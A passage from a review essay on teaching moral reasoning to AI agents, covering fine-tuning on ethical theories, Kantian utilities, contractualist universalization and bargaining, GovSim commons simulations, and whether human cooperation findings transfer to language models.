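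Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other simple games. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that the training was long and the test games resembled the training game, so the results can't establish that the model learned a general principle. The choice of partner adds to this doubt, because a model that cooperates steadily with tit-for-tat will rarely encounter a defection, so its training does little to distinguish "cooperate with cooperators" from "always cooperate".

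### Reasoning by a named theory

An and Du wanted to teach a model a way of reasoning that it could apply to unfamiliar dilemmas. They took 680 dilemmas from an existing collection, each with two options and no agreed answer. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and they treated the option it chose under each theory as that theory's correct answer.

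In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. Claude's utilitarian answer was to kill the enemy, and its other two answers were to refuse.

An and Du then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each theory. They trained the copies on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed and kept 50 others for testing. A copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. The test prompts did not mention any theory.

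| Theory the copy was trained on | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | no improvement |

The scores measure how well a model's choices fit one theory compared with the other two, using a formula that magnifies the differences. A score of 0.964 therefore does not mean that 96% of the choices were utilitarian. An and Du also picked the best scores by looking at the test dilemmas, which somewhat inflates the results. The deontological copy gained 0.450 by halfway through training, then got worse.

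They suggest that training in virtue ethics failed because the model already favored virtue ethics. This can't be the whole explanation, since a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement and training lowered it. Virtue ethics may also be harder to teach through choices between two options. With three theories and two options, at least two theories always recommend the same option, so it is often hard to tell from a choice which theory the model is following.

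The utilitarian result is large enough to show that the training changed how the model handled dilemmas it had not seen. But the test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, and Claude wrote the answers for both. The model learned to match Claude's answers about what a utilitarian would choose, and its bonus for vocabulary did not depend on whether its stated reasons led to the choice.

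### A Kantian utility from economics

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) taught a model through worked examples instead of rewards. They first tested GPT-4o on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, compared with 30% for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Describing selfish or Kantian preferences in the prompt did not make it respond consistently to the payoffs.

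Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each, all from this one game. Each example worked step by step through the payoffs to the best strategy. One version learned from the choices of *homo economicus*, economists' name for an agent that maximizes its own payoff. The other learned from *homo moralis*, whose utility for a strategy x is

U(x) = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what it expects the partner to do) + κ × (own payoff if the partner also followed x)

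The second part expresses Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The weight κ runs from 0 to 1, and Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating loses 1 point in the first part of the formula. It gains 2 points in the second part, because universal cooperation yields 3 and universal defection yields 1. The agent cooperates if 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, that is, when κ is above one third. This holds whatever the partner does, so *homo moralis* is as exploitable here as an altruist.

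The two differ in other games, because *homo moralis* gives no weight to the partner's payoff. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 45 points, while a second player who defects on a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the first player with 10. Each player is equally likely to move first or second. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. The Kantian part of the formula therefore favours defecting as the second player. It would favour cooperating if mutual cooperation gave each player 55.

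After a partner cooperated, the fine-tuned moral model cooperated 32% of the time in the first case and always in the second. The original GPT-4o cooperated at least 90% of the time in both. This is good evidence that the moral model had learned to respond to what would happen if everyone followed its strategy. But with half the weight on self-interest and the beliefs the model reported, the full formula favours defecting in both cases, so the model did not follow all of it.

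### A principle, a habit or a label?

A model can earn moral rewards without learning the principle its designer intended. For example, Tennant and colleagues trained one Gemma model to play a two-action game selfishly. When they swapped the labels of the actions, the model looked moral, apparently because it had learned to prefer a label regardless of what the action did.

The order of the options could have a similar effect in An and Du's dilemmas. Claude's deontological answer was the first option about 75% of the time, and its utilitarian answer was first about 59% of the time. Unless the options were shuffled, a model could have looked more utilitarian simply because it picked the second option more often.

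Lu and colleagues' selfish model always cooperated when it moved first. It did so even in the game where mutual cooperation was worth 45 points, although its own predictions about the partner implied an average of about 28 points for cooperating and 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that it learned to do this because the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice.

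Both fine-tuned models also deviated from their intended utilities in the ultimatum game, which they were not trained on. In the most unequal version, the responder gets 15 points by accepting and 10 by rejecting. Both utilities recommend accepting, since 15 is more than 10 and universal rejection would leave everyone with 10. The selfish model rejected the offer every time, and the moral model accepted it only 2% of the time. The original GPT-4o had accepted it 54% of the time, so in this case fine-tuning moved both models further from those utilities.

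Lu and colleagues report more encouraging results from asking the models how willing they would be to buy a driverless car that sacrifices its passengers when this saves more lives. The moral model rated its willingness at 66 out of 100 if a family member would be on board and 67 if a coworker would be. Lu and colleagues attribute the similar ratings to the model treating everyone alike, but the original GPT-4o gave 66 and 71, so the fine-tuning had changed little. The selfish model's rating fell from 87.5 with a coworker to 20 with a family member. But it expressed no interest in a car that would protect the family member, which is hard to explain as self-interest.

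They also had two copies of each model set prices for competing firms. Under a prompt that stressed long-term profit, the moral models charged less than the selfish ones or GPT-4o. Under a prompt that encouraged undercutting, they charged less than the price that ordinary competition would produce. These low prices would benefit customers, but they don't follow from the *homo moralis* formula. The formula counts only the firms' profits, so a firm that considers what would happen if both firms charged its price should move towards the monopoly price. The low prices must have come from something else in the model, and with only three runs per pairing they may not be reliable.

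Developers can guard against some of these errors by shuffling the labels and the order of the options, and by training on games where the same principle calls for different actions. They should also check the agent's choices against what the formula recommends, because behaviour that looks moral may have nothing to do with the principle.

### Who chooses the principle?

Tennant and colleagues leave open which values an agent should have, and treat the values in their method as interchangeable. In their population study, for example, changing a minus sign to a plus turns the rule-following agent, which is penalized for betraying cooperators, into one that is rewarded for it. The method can instill good or bad principles, depending on who writes the reward.

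A company may have a financial reason not to choose the most moral agent. In Lu and colleagues' pricing game, the two firms together earn 67.5 per round at the monopoly price and 44.6 at the competitive price. GPT-4o set the highest prices without fine-tuning, so a firm interested only in profit would prefer not to fine-tune it.

Outsiders can at least dispute an explicit reward. Anyone who reads the utilitarian formula can see that it adds up only the two players' payoffs, so it would ignore the customers of two firms that fix prices. Such an omission would be much harder to find in values that a model had learned from thousands of human ratings.

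The choice is less visible when another model supplies the answers. In *MoralReason*, Claude Sonnet 4's interpretation determined what "deontology" meant, and all three theories come from the Western tradition. An and Du suggest adding theories from other traditions and involving people in defining the theories.

*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining predefined moral rewards with reward models learned from data. If the data came from the people an agent affects, their judgments could correct a crude predefined reward. But someone would still have to decide whose judgments to collect and how much weight to give them when they conflict with the stated principle. Contractualists would instead look for principles that all the people affected could accept.

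## Can agents decide by asking what everyone could agree to?

In most psychological theories of moral judgment, people apply rules, weigh consequences, or do both. The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues argue that people also judge by imagining what those affected would agree to, as contractualists recommend. An agent that could do this could manage without a principle for every situation, but it would have to know what other people would accept.

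Their studies describe two ways of imagining an agreement. One is universalization, which means considering what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. The other is virtual bargaining, which means considering what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Suppose twenty people fish on a lake, and each could buy a second boat. One extra boat earns its owner 1 point and leaves plenty of fish for everyone else. Twenty extra boats would empty the lake and leave each person 1 point worse off. If only John plans to buy one, his purchase raises the group's total from 0 to 1, so weighing the consequences gives no reason to stop him. Yet many people would object, "What if everybody did that?"

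Taken literally, that question would make it wrong to become a dentist, since a society of dentists would collapse. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, therefore propose that people imagine everyone feeling free to act, which leads only those who want to act to do so. Few people want to be dentists, so that freedom does no harm. They express the judgment as a probability:

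P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) is everyone's total welfare if they all did. τ sets how much the difference in welfare matters, and β is a general leaning towards allowing or forbidding. With τ = 0.2 and β = −1, John's boat has a 77% chance of seeming acceptable if he is the only one who wants a boat, because U(1) = 1. If all twenty people want one, U(20) = −20 and the chance falls to 5%, even if only John will buy a boat.

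To test the idea, Levine and colleagues asked people to imagine twenty vacationers at a lake and a powerful new fishing hook. The fish could survive if one or two people used the hook, but more than seven would wipe them out. One vacationer, John, wanted to use it and knew that nobody else would. His plan was acceptable to 76% of participants when the others weren't interested in the hook, but to only 44% when the others wanted it and held back to protect the fish. The consequences of John's act were the same in both versions, and no rule forbade it.

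Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a social norm. In another experiment, all the vacationers wanted the hook but stuck to traditional methods out of personal commitment. 93% of participants found John's plan acceptable if the lake had no limit, but only 51% did if widespread use of the hook would destroy the fish. A norm alone cannot explain this difference, because the others behaved the same way in both cases.

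In another version, John owned a tour boat and could raise his profits with a new motor oil. If all the fishermen used the oil too, the fish would die, but John's business would not suffer. Participants still objected more when the fishermen wanted the oil, so they were counting everyone's welfare. Under Lu and colleagues' Kantian formula, which counts only the agent's own payoff, John should use the oil.

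Not everyone universalizes. When Levine and colleagues varied how many people wanted the hook, 55% of participants always allowed John to use it and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their judgments, mostly around the point where the lake would begin to be harmed. These figures exclude half of the 700 people recruited, who failed comprehension questions about the story.

Children aged 4 to 11 heard about a boy who wanted to take a stone from a path for his collection. They were more likely to allow it when no other child wanted a stone than when others did. But of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 allowed it only when no other child wanted a stone, and 11 allowed it only when others did. This suggests that some young children can universalize, but most did not do so here.

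### When people think a rule may be broken

Universalization can produce a rule where none exists, and virtual bargaining can help decide when to break an existing rule. In *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), a stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue or pouring bleach on the lawn. This would violate the neighbour's property rights, but the neighbour might gladly accept a blue house for a share of a million dollars.

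The researchers varied the offer from $100 to $1 million and described ten kinds of damage. A separate group estimated how much an owner would want in return for each kind. If people imagine a bargain, Hank's act should seem more acceptable as the offer rises and less acceptable as the owner's likely demand rises. Both effects appeared, and a simple regression captured them:

log odds of "acceptable" = constant + 0.136 × log(offer) − 0.212 × log(owner's demand)

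A person who only added up gains and losses would show the same pattern, so the researchers also asked how much Hank owed his neighbour. Many participants split the money equally, which caring about the neighbour does not by itself explain. Others gave the neighbour roughly what the damage would be worth to an owner, and adding up gains and losses does not explain why the payment should match the damage.

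The researchers then tested whether the payment was part of a deal. Hank was offered $1 million to paint the house of a stranger, Steve. He had also read about Carol, whose house someone else had painted by accident. About 42% of participants wanted Hank to accept and pay only Steve, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol. Fewer than 2% chose to give the money to charity, which would probably have done the most good. People seem to have felt that Hank owed Steve something because he needed Steve's agreement.

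Another 42% wanted Hank to refuse. In the first experiment, about 60% of participants had rejected every case they saw, as strict rule-followers would. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them may have imagined a neighbour who would refuse to bargain. In a later experiment, participants were less willing to accept a deal when they heard that the neighbour was unreasonable. But the original refusals could equally have come from respect for the rule, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

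### Cheaper ways to approximate an agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems aim for the agreement that everyone affected would reach with full information and unlimited time. No agent can work this out for every decision, so agents should use methods that take less time and computation and usually come close to that agreement.

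Having people actually negotiate, as citizens' assemblies and legislatures do, takes the most effort. An agent could instead simulate the negotiation, or universalize, which leaves out most details about individuals. Following a rule that earlier agreements produced takes the least effort. As a middle option between negotiating each case and following fixed rules, people could agree on how much weight to give each other's welfare, and an agent could use those weights in many decisions.

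To define the ideal, the proposal borrows the Nash bargaining solution from economics, which chooses the arrangement with the largest product of everyone's gains. Suppose Hank is offered $10,000 for damage that his neighbour would tolerate for $2,000. If Hank pays the neighbour s dollars, the product is

(10,000 − s) × (s − 2,000)

The product of their gains is largest at s = $6,000, where each gains $4,000. Splitting the offer equally gives the neighbour $5,000 and reaches 94% of the maximum product, so it is a very good shortcut in this case. Paying only for the $2,000 of damage makes the product zero, because the neighbour gains nothing.

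The agent should choose the method m with the highest expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of using m

An agent would therefore follow rules in familiar, low-stakes cases and simulate a bargain when a case is unusual or a mistake would be serious. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m., but enforcing the ban helps nobody if every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party.

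Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible version, and it needs more work before an agent could use it. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the product of two people's gains by 10,000 but the cost by only 100, so changing the units alone could make an expensive method worthwhile. Two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the agent must first exclude arrangements that make people worse off.

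In a small demonstration, they also prompted four language models to judge 240 cases an AI agent might face. In one case, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator it cannot contact. Following the usual rule was best in half the cases, while in the rest, breaking it would benefit everyone involved.

Models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. When the prompt told models to choose a method based on how unusual the case was and what was at stake, accuracy and length were in between. This prompt helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. Models that simply gave an answer were already reasonably accurate.

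The researchers wrote the cases themselves and counted as correct the outcome they thought a bargain would produce. The results are good evidence that a prompt can change how models reason, but much weaker evidence that the people affected would accept the models' decisions, because the researchers didn't ask any of them.

The underlying claim about people is also disputed. *Resource rational contractualism* argues that people follow rules and weigh consequences as shortcuts to mutually beneficial agreements. A commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), replies that people's capacity to compute does not by itself determine which kind of judgment they use. If so, agents that choose a method by how much computation it takes may not choose as people do, although choosing this way could still be useful.

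### GovSim and the universalization prompt

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier paper with the best-known test of universalization in language models. It introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, fishing ends for good.

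Five agents that take 10 tons each leave 50 tons, which grow back to 100. If they take 12 each, the lake falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

Most groups collapsed, often in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53% of runs, and only five of the models did so in any run. The more successful models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not communicate. Adding a newcomer told to care only about profit cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33%.

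The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. On average, groups lasted four months longer. The table shows how often the resource lasted all twelve months, with and without this sentence.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 20% → 100% | 40% → 100% |
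| Qwen-110B | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 20% → 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% → 100% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

These effects are large, but they may have little to do with moral reasoning. The sentence told agents the safe limit, which many of them could not work out. Piatti and colleagues found that models that calculated the limit better also kept their resources going longer. Even a selfish agent could have used the number if it cared about its catch over the whole year. Pires and colleagues tested the same kind of question without a number and found no consistent effect, although the models in their study were judging reputations. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which tests a different coordination method in GovSim, leaves the sentence out because it would give agents the reasoning they are supposed to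 produce.

GovSim also differs from the hook story in that one agent's extra catch does harm. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11, the lake has only 98 tons the next month. An agent that considered only the actual consequences could therefore see a reason to hold back. A stricter test of universalization would use a lake where one agent's extra catch was harmless.

Newer models need the hint less. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake in every run without the hint. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without it and all twelve with it. When one GPT-4o-mini agent was placed among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, because the lake had already lost too many fish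 before the agents could talk.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a game in which four equal agents share a pool of money that regrows in the same way. GPT-5, o3 and three other models sustained the pool in every run, while o4-mini did so in 40% of runs. However, agents have less incentive to take more in this game than in GovSim, because an agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point directly but loses 0.75 from its share of what remains in the pool.

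The problem gets harder again when agents must eat to survive. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested groups of five agents that each needed 7 units of fish a month. The lake could supply 50 units a month, more than the 35 they needed in total. But across eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, groups got through twelve months without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs. When the agents could write and vote on their own laws, this rose to 75%, although the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

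### Whose agreement, and on what terms?

An imagined agreement depends on who takes part in it. For example, a price-fixing deal would look ideal if customers were left out of the bargaining. Levine and colleagues leave open how people decide who counts as affected. They suggest universalization for large groups partly because an agent that had to include everyone would often face a huge negotiation.

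Universalization runs into a problem when the agents are copies of one model. The answer to the dentist problem relies on people wanting different things, but identical agents may all want the same thing, as in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment with two roads. If everyone felt free to take either road, identical agents might all choose the same one and cause a jam, so universalization could rule out both roads. The agents would need a rule that treats them differently, such as taking turns or drawing lots.

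Even when everyone is included in the bargain, some may have little power. The Nash solution chooses the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 points. If both would get nothing without a deal, they split the points equally. If one could get 60 on its own and the other nothing, the product is (x − 60)(100 − x), where x is the stronger agent's share. This is largest at x = 80, so the stronger agent gets 80 and the weaker one 20. Both gain 20 points, but the agreement preserves the 60-point gap they started with.

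Philosophers disagree about whether this is a flaw. David Gauthier's version of contractualism lets people's assets and alternatives affect the bargain. John Rawls instead asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but the stronger agent in this example does none of these things. A designer would still have to decide what baseline is fair.

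An agent's ability to find a fair agreement is also of little use if another agent has the power to ignore it. Borah gave one of four agents the right to move last and take as much as it liked of what the others had left in a shared pool. Across six models, the pool lasted in an average of 90% of runs when the agents were equals and 23% when one had this power. The figure fell to 13% when the powerful agent could also lie about the size of the pool. GPT-5 always sustained the pool among equals and never did with such an agent.

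Sometimes no arrangement benefits everyone. In Rehm's harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can feed only four of the five agents. An agent gains nothing from a law that names it for expulsion, so it has no reason to consent. But if the agents choose by lot who must leave, each one behind a veil of ignorance has a four in five chance of staying, which may be better than losing the lake.

The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to it, and only 2.5% of groups got through the year without starvation. Giving the group 100 spare units at the start raised this to 27.5%, and nearly all the successful groups kept all five members by sharing the reserve. Letting agents reason at greater length also raised it to 27.5%, but every successful group avoided starvation by expelling members. Finding resources that make an acceptable bargain possible may therefore matter more than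 simulating a better bargain.

### Guessing wrong about what others would accept

People who imagine an agreement can easily imagine one that suits them. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who decides that the neighbour never liked his lawn and would welcome the bleach. Honest guesses can be wrong too. Most owners might accept a small sum for a blue mailbox, but an owner whose grandfather had made it by hand might not.

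To model what people judged acceptable, the researchers assumed that people allowed for unusual owners by using an amount that would satisfy 90% of owners. That margin might be sensible for one person's rare decision, but an agent that used it for a million such decisions could wrong 100,000 people. Many agents running the same model would also tend to repeat the same mistake, so errors about an unusual group might not cancel out.

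Software agents have an advantage over Hank because they can often ask the people affected. Messaging a file's owner takes little effort, and the agent then doesn't have to guess what the owner would accept. When an agent can't ask, Levine and colleagues suggest having several AI systems argue for different stakeholders and letting a committee of people accept or reject the result. Developers could then train models on the accepted agreements. The committee's review would provide a check that their demonstration lacked, as long as the committee represented those affected.

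### The same act under another description

Universalization requires choosing a rule, and one act can fit many rules. If John uses the new hook on July 17, the rule might be "everybody may use the hook", "everybody named John may use it" or "everybody may use it on July 17". The lake's fish population collapses under the first rule but may survive under the others. Levine and colleagues say it is an open question how people choose the relevant rule. An agent that wanted to use the hook could look for a rule narrow enough to permit it.

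Language models respond to how a problem is described even when they have no such motive. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every GovSim run but never sustained the pasture, although the arithmetic was identical. In another version, Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with trash that housemates had to remove. Most of the models that had depleted the lake kept the house habitable for twelve months. Some proposed a cleaning rota, but no rota came up in the fishing version. The models may have drawn on what people write about sharing chores instead of working out what everyone could accept.

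Rehm found that the way a law was described also affected how agents voted. He took one law that expelled a member and changed when it would take effect. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the law applied at once and the ballot named the victim, compared with 55% when it applied only in a later crisis and the ballot showed no immediate effect. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words and so had not missed it.

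A contractualist could defend part of this difference, since voters who do not know the victim are closer to Rawls's veil of ignorance. The agents' sensitivity to wording is harder to defend. In the harshest conditions, changing one sentence in the prompt could move agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%. If an agent's consent depends this much on wording, whoever writes the prompt can largely decide what the group agrees to. Designers can check for this by describing the same decision to an agent in several ways, and can ask the people affected whenever its answer changes.

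## Do findings about human moral psychology hold for artificial agents?

Designers who build guilt, reputation or universalization into an agent rely on transfer, the assumption that findings from research on people also hold for artificial agents. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by giving language models the experiments that psychologists gave people.

### Reasons to expect transfer

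Language models learned from human writing, which is full of promises, bargains, grudges and apologies, so they may have picked up the habits it describes. They have picked up some bad ones. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which models were hostile to political out-groups, much as people are. This argument doesn't apply to agents that learn from scratch inside a game, because they aren't trained on human writing.

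Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, in their project at the Centre for Human Progress, give further reasons to draw on human cooperation when designing artificial agents. Humans are the only species that cooperates among millions of strangers, and societies have left a long record of arrangements that worked or failed. Philosophers have long argued about what makes an agreement fair, and their work gives designers standards for judging agents. People may also find an agent easier to predict and trust if it reasons about norms as they do.

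Only the argument from the historical record depends on findings about humans holding for artificial agents. A standard of fairness can apply to an agent however it works internally, and the point about trust is a reason to make agents resemble people, which they may not yet do. Levine and Muthukrishna treat the question of whether the findings transfer as open, since they plan to test which mechanisms from human societies help populations of agents.

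Findings about incentives should transfer best. For example, indirect reciprocity benefits the donor under the same condition whether the donor is a person or a program. The contracts in CoopEval worked on models instructed to maximize only their own points. Claims about guilt, intuition or a sense of fairness are riskier to apply to artificial agents, because they describe how human minds work and an agent may have no equivalent.

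### Reasons to doubt it

A bad reputation threatens an artificial agent less than it threatens a person, who has only one body and one history. A firm can run a thousand copies of an agent, delete them and start again under new names. Agents also lack family ties, which are among the oldest sources of human cooperation. They don't go hungry or feel pain, so a loss matters to a learning agent only to the extent that it lowers the agent's reward.

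Developers can also change an agent's dispositions from one version to the next. Researchers still use Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 account of human fairness, but a finding about a language model may be out of date within a year. In Affonso's games, for example, GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less than GPT-4o Mini.

It is also unclear which humans an agent should resemble. The Centre for Human Progress cites a study of 15 populations, including Hadza foragers and wage workers in rural Missouri, in which people from larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide for researchers, warns that language models often miss the diversity of human answers and give more extreme answers than people do on moral questions.

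### Fixed partners, rival groups and similar agents

People cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours. In a 2014 experiment, each player in a virtual ring was linked to k neighbours. In every round, a player could pay a cost c per neighbour to give each one a benefit b. Cooperation lasted when b/c was greater than k, for example when b was six times c and each player had two neighbours. With the same payoffs, cooperation did not last when players met new partners every round.

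*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with nearly the same instructions, including one to pretend to be human. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the payoffs, and cooperation in its groups rose and fell every other round. GPT-4 cooperated more with changing partners than with fixed ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

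GPT-4 did respond to some of the same things as people. It cooperated more when gifts grew enough relative to the number of neighbours, and less as the researchers replaced its cooperative neighbours with defectors. But the models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning before answering. Predicting its partner's move first had helped GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' experiment, and might have helped it here. The result is good evidence against assuming that findings about people hold for models, but it is of little use for judging models that reason before they act.

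The evidence is more favourable for super-additive cooperation, the theory that neither repeated interaction nor group rivalry reliably sustains human cooperation alone, but the combination does. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this with six copies of a small model playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the repetition condition, every agent played every other. In the rivalry condition, the agents formed two teams of three and played only the other team. In the combined condition, they had teams but played everyone. The table shows how often they cooperated.

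| Model | Repetition | Rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combination raised cooperation in two of the three models. Tonini and Galke suspect that Cogito did not understand the game well, because it answered questions about the rules and its opponents less accurately.

However, the prompt also gave the agents a different goal in each condition: the highest personal score under repetition, the highest group score under rivalry, and both in the combined condition. Each agent got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. Two teammates therefore earn their group 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent maximizing its group's score should always cooperate with a teammate, and teammates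 met only in the combined condition.

Simple addition could therefore explain the increase, most of which came from games between teammates. In the first round, cooperation with unidentified partners also rose, from 27% to 39% in Qwen3 and from 29% to 43% in Phi-4, but two in five of those partners were teammates. The models may have behaved like the people in the theory even if rivalry had no effect on them.

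The third test uses the fact that agents can be near-copies of each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 if only it defects and 0 if only it cooperates. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then yields 3s on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better once s exceeds one third.

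Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation beginning between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about which choice served them best and rarely mentioned the group's welfare, so this pattern differs from favouritism towards one's own model family.

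Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because an agent's choice does not cause its partner's. Evidential decision theory allows an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. This argument has usually seemed a curiosity when applied to two people, who decide separately, but it is more plausible for two agents that run the same model. The experiment therefore supports a way of achieving cooperation that depends on this difference between agents and people.

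That route is easy to abuse. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random similarity scores. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A dishonest partner could presumably get the same response by inventing a score.

### Does reflection make people selfish?

The claim that people are generous by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect has had an unusually direct test in machines. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) drew this conclusion in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* after finding, in ten studies, that people who decided faster cooperated more. Quick deciders might differ from slow ones in other ways, so the researchers also hurried some participants and made others wait. In a public goods game among four strangers, the hurried participants contributed 8.6 percentage points more.

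*Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of that experiment, all with plans fixed in advance. The hurried participants contributed 0.37 points less than those who waited, practically no difference. When the researchers counted only people who obeyed the time limits, as the original analysis had, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more.

The second figure is misleading because it excludes about two thirds of the hurried participants, who missed their deadline, but only 7.5% of the others, who answered too soon. Even if hurrying has no effect and both groups contribute 50% on average, this can create a gap. If the third who meet the deadline contribute 60% and the rest of the hurried group contribute 45%, excluding the rest creates a gap of 10 points. The full comparison avoids this error but understates any real effect, since most of the hurried group took longer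 than intended.

A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues) pooled 82 experiments with 29,087 participants and found that intuition had a small positive effect on cooperation. But there was no detectable effect without the six experiments that prompted people to rely on emotion over reason.

Researchers still disagree about how to test whether intuition favors cooperation. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that time pressure increased cooperation once researchers dealt with missed deadlines and checked that participants understood the game. The paper describes this as the first such result from a group independent of the original one. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* objects that participants in earlier studies could think for as long as they liked while reading the instructions. It reports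 that people under time pressure cooperated less when the limit applied to the instructions themselves. Intuition may affect cooperation in some settings, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

### Reasoning models that give less

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found in language models the pattern that researchers had trouble finding in people. They gave pairs of models single-round games, 100 times each, with one model in each pair answering directly and the other reasoning first. The last column comes from the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of 100 points to give away.

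| Direct → reasoning | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

When the models played ten rounds in groups of four, groups of GPT-4o agents kept cooperating and earned far more than groups of o1 agents. In a group with two of each, cooperation began at around 57% and settled below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned overall.

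Li and Shirado present these results as a parallel with human behavior, though they note that researchers still dispute the human finding. If the human effect is absent or tiny, the models behave as a theory predicted people would rather than as people do, so the results are not a case of a human finding holding for artificial agents.

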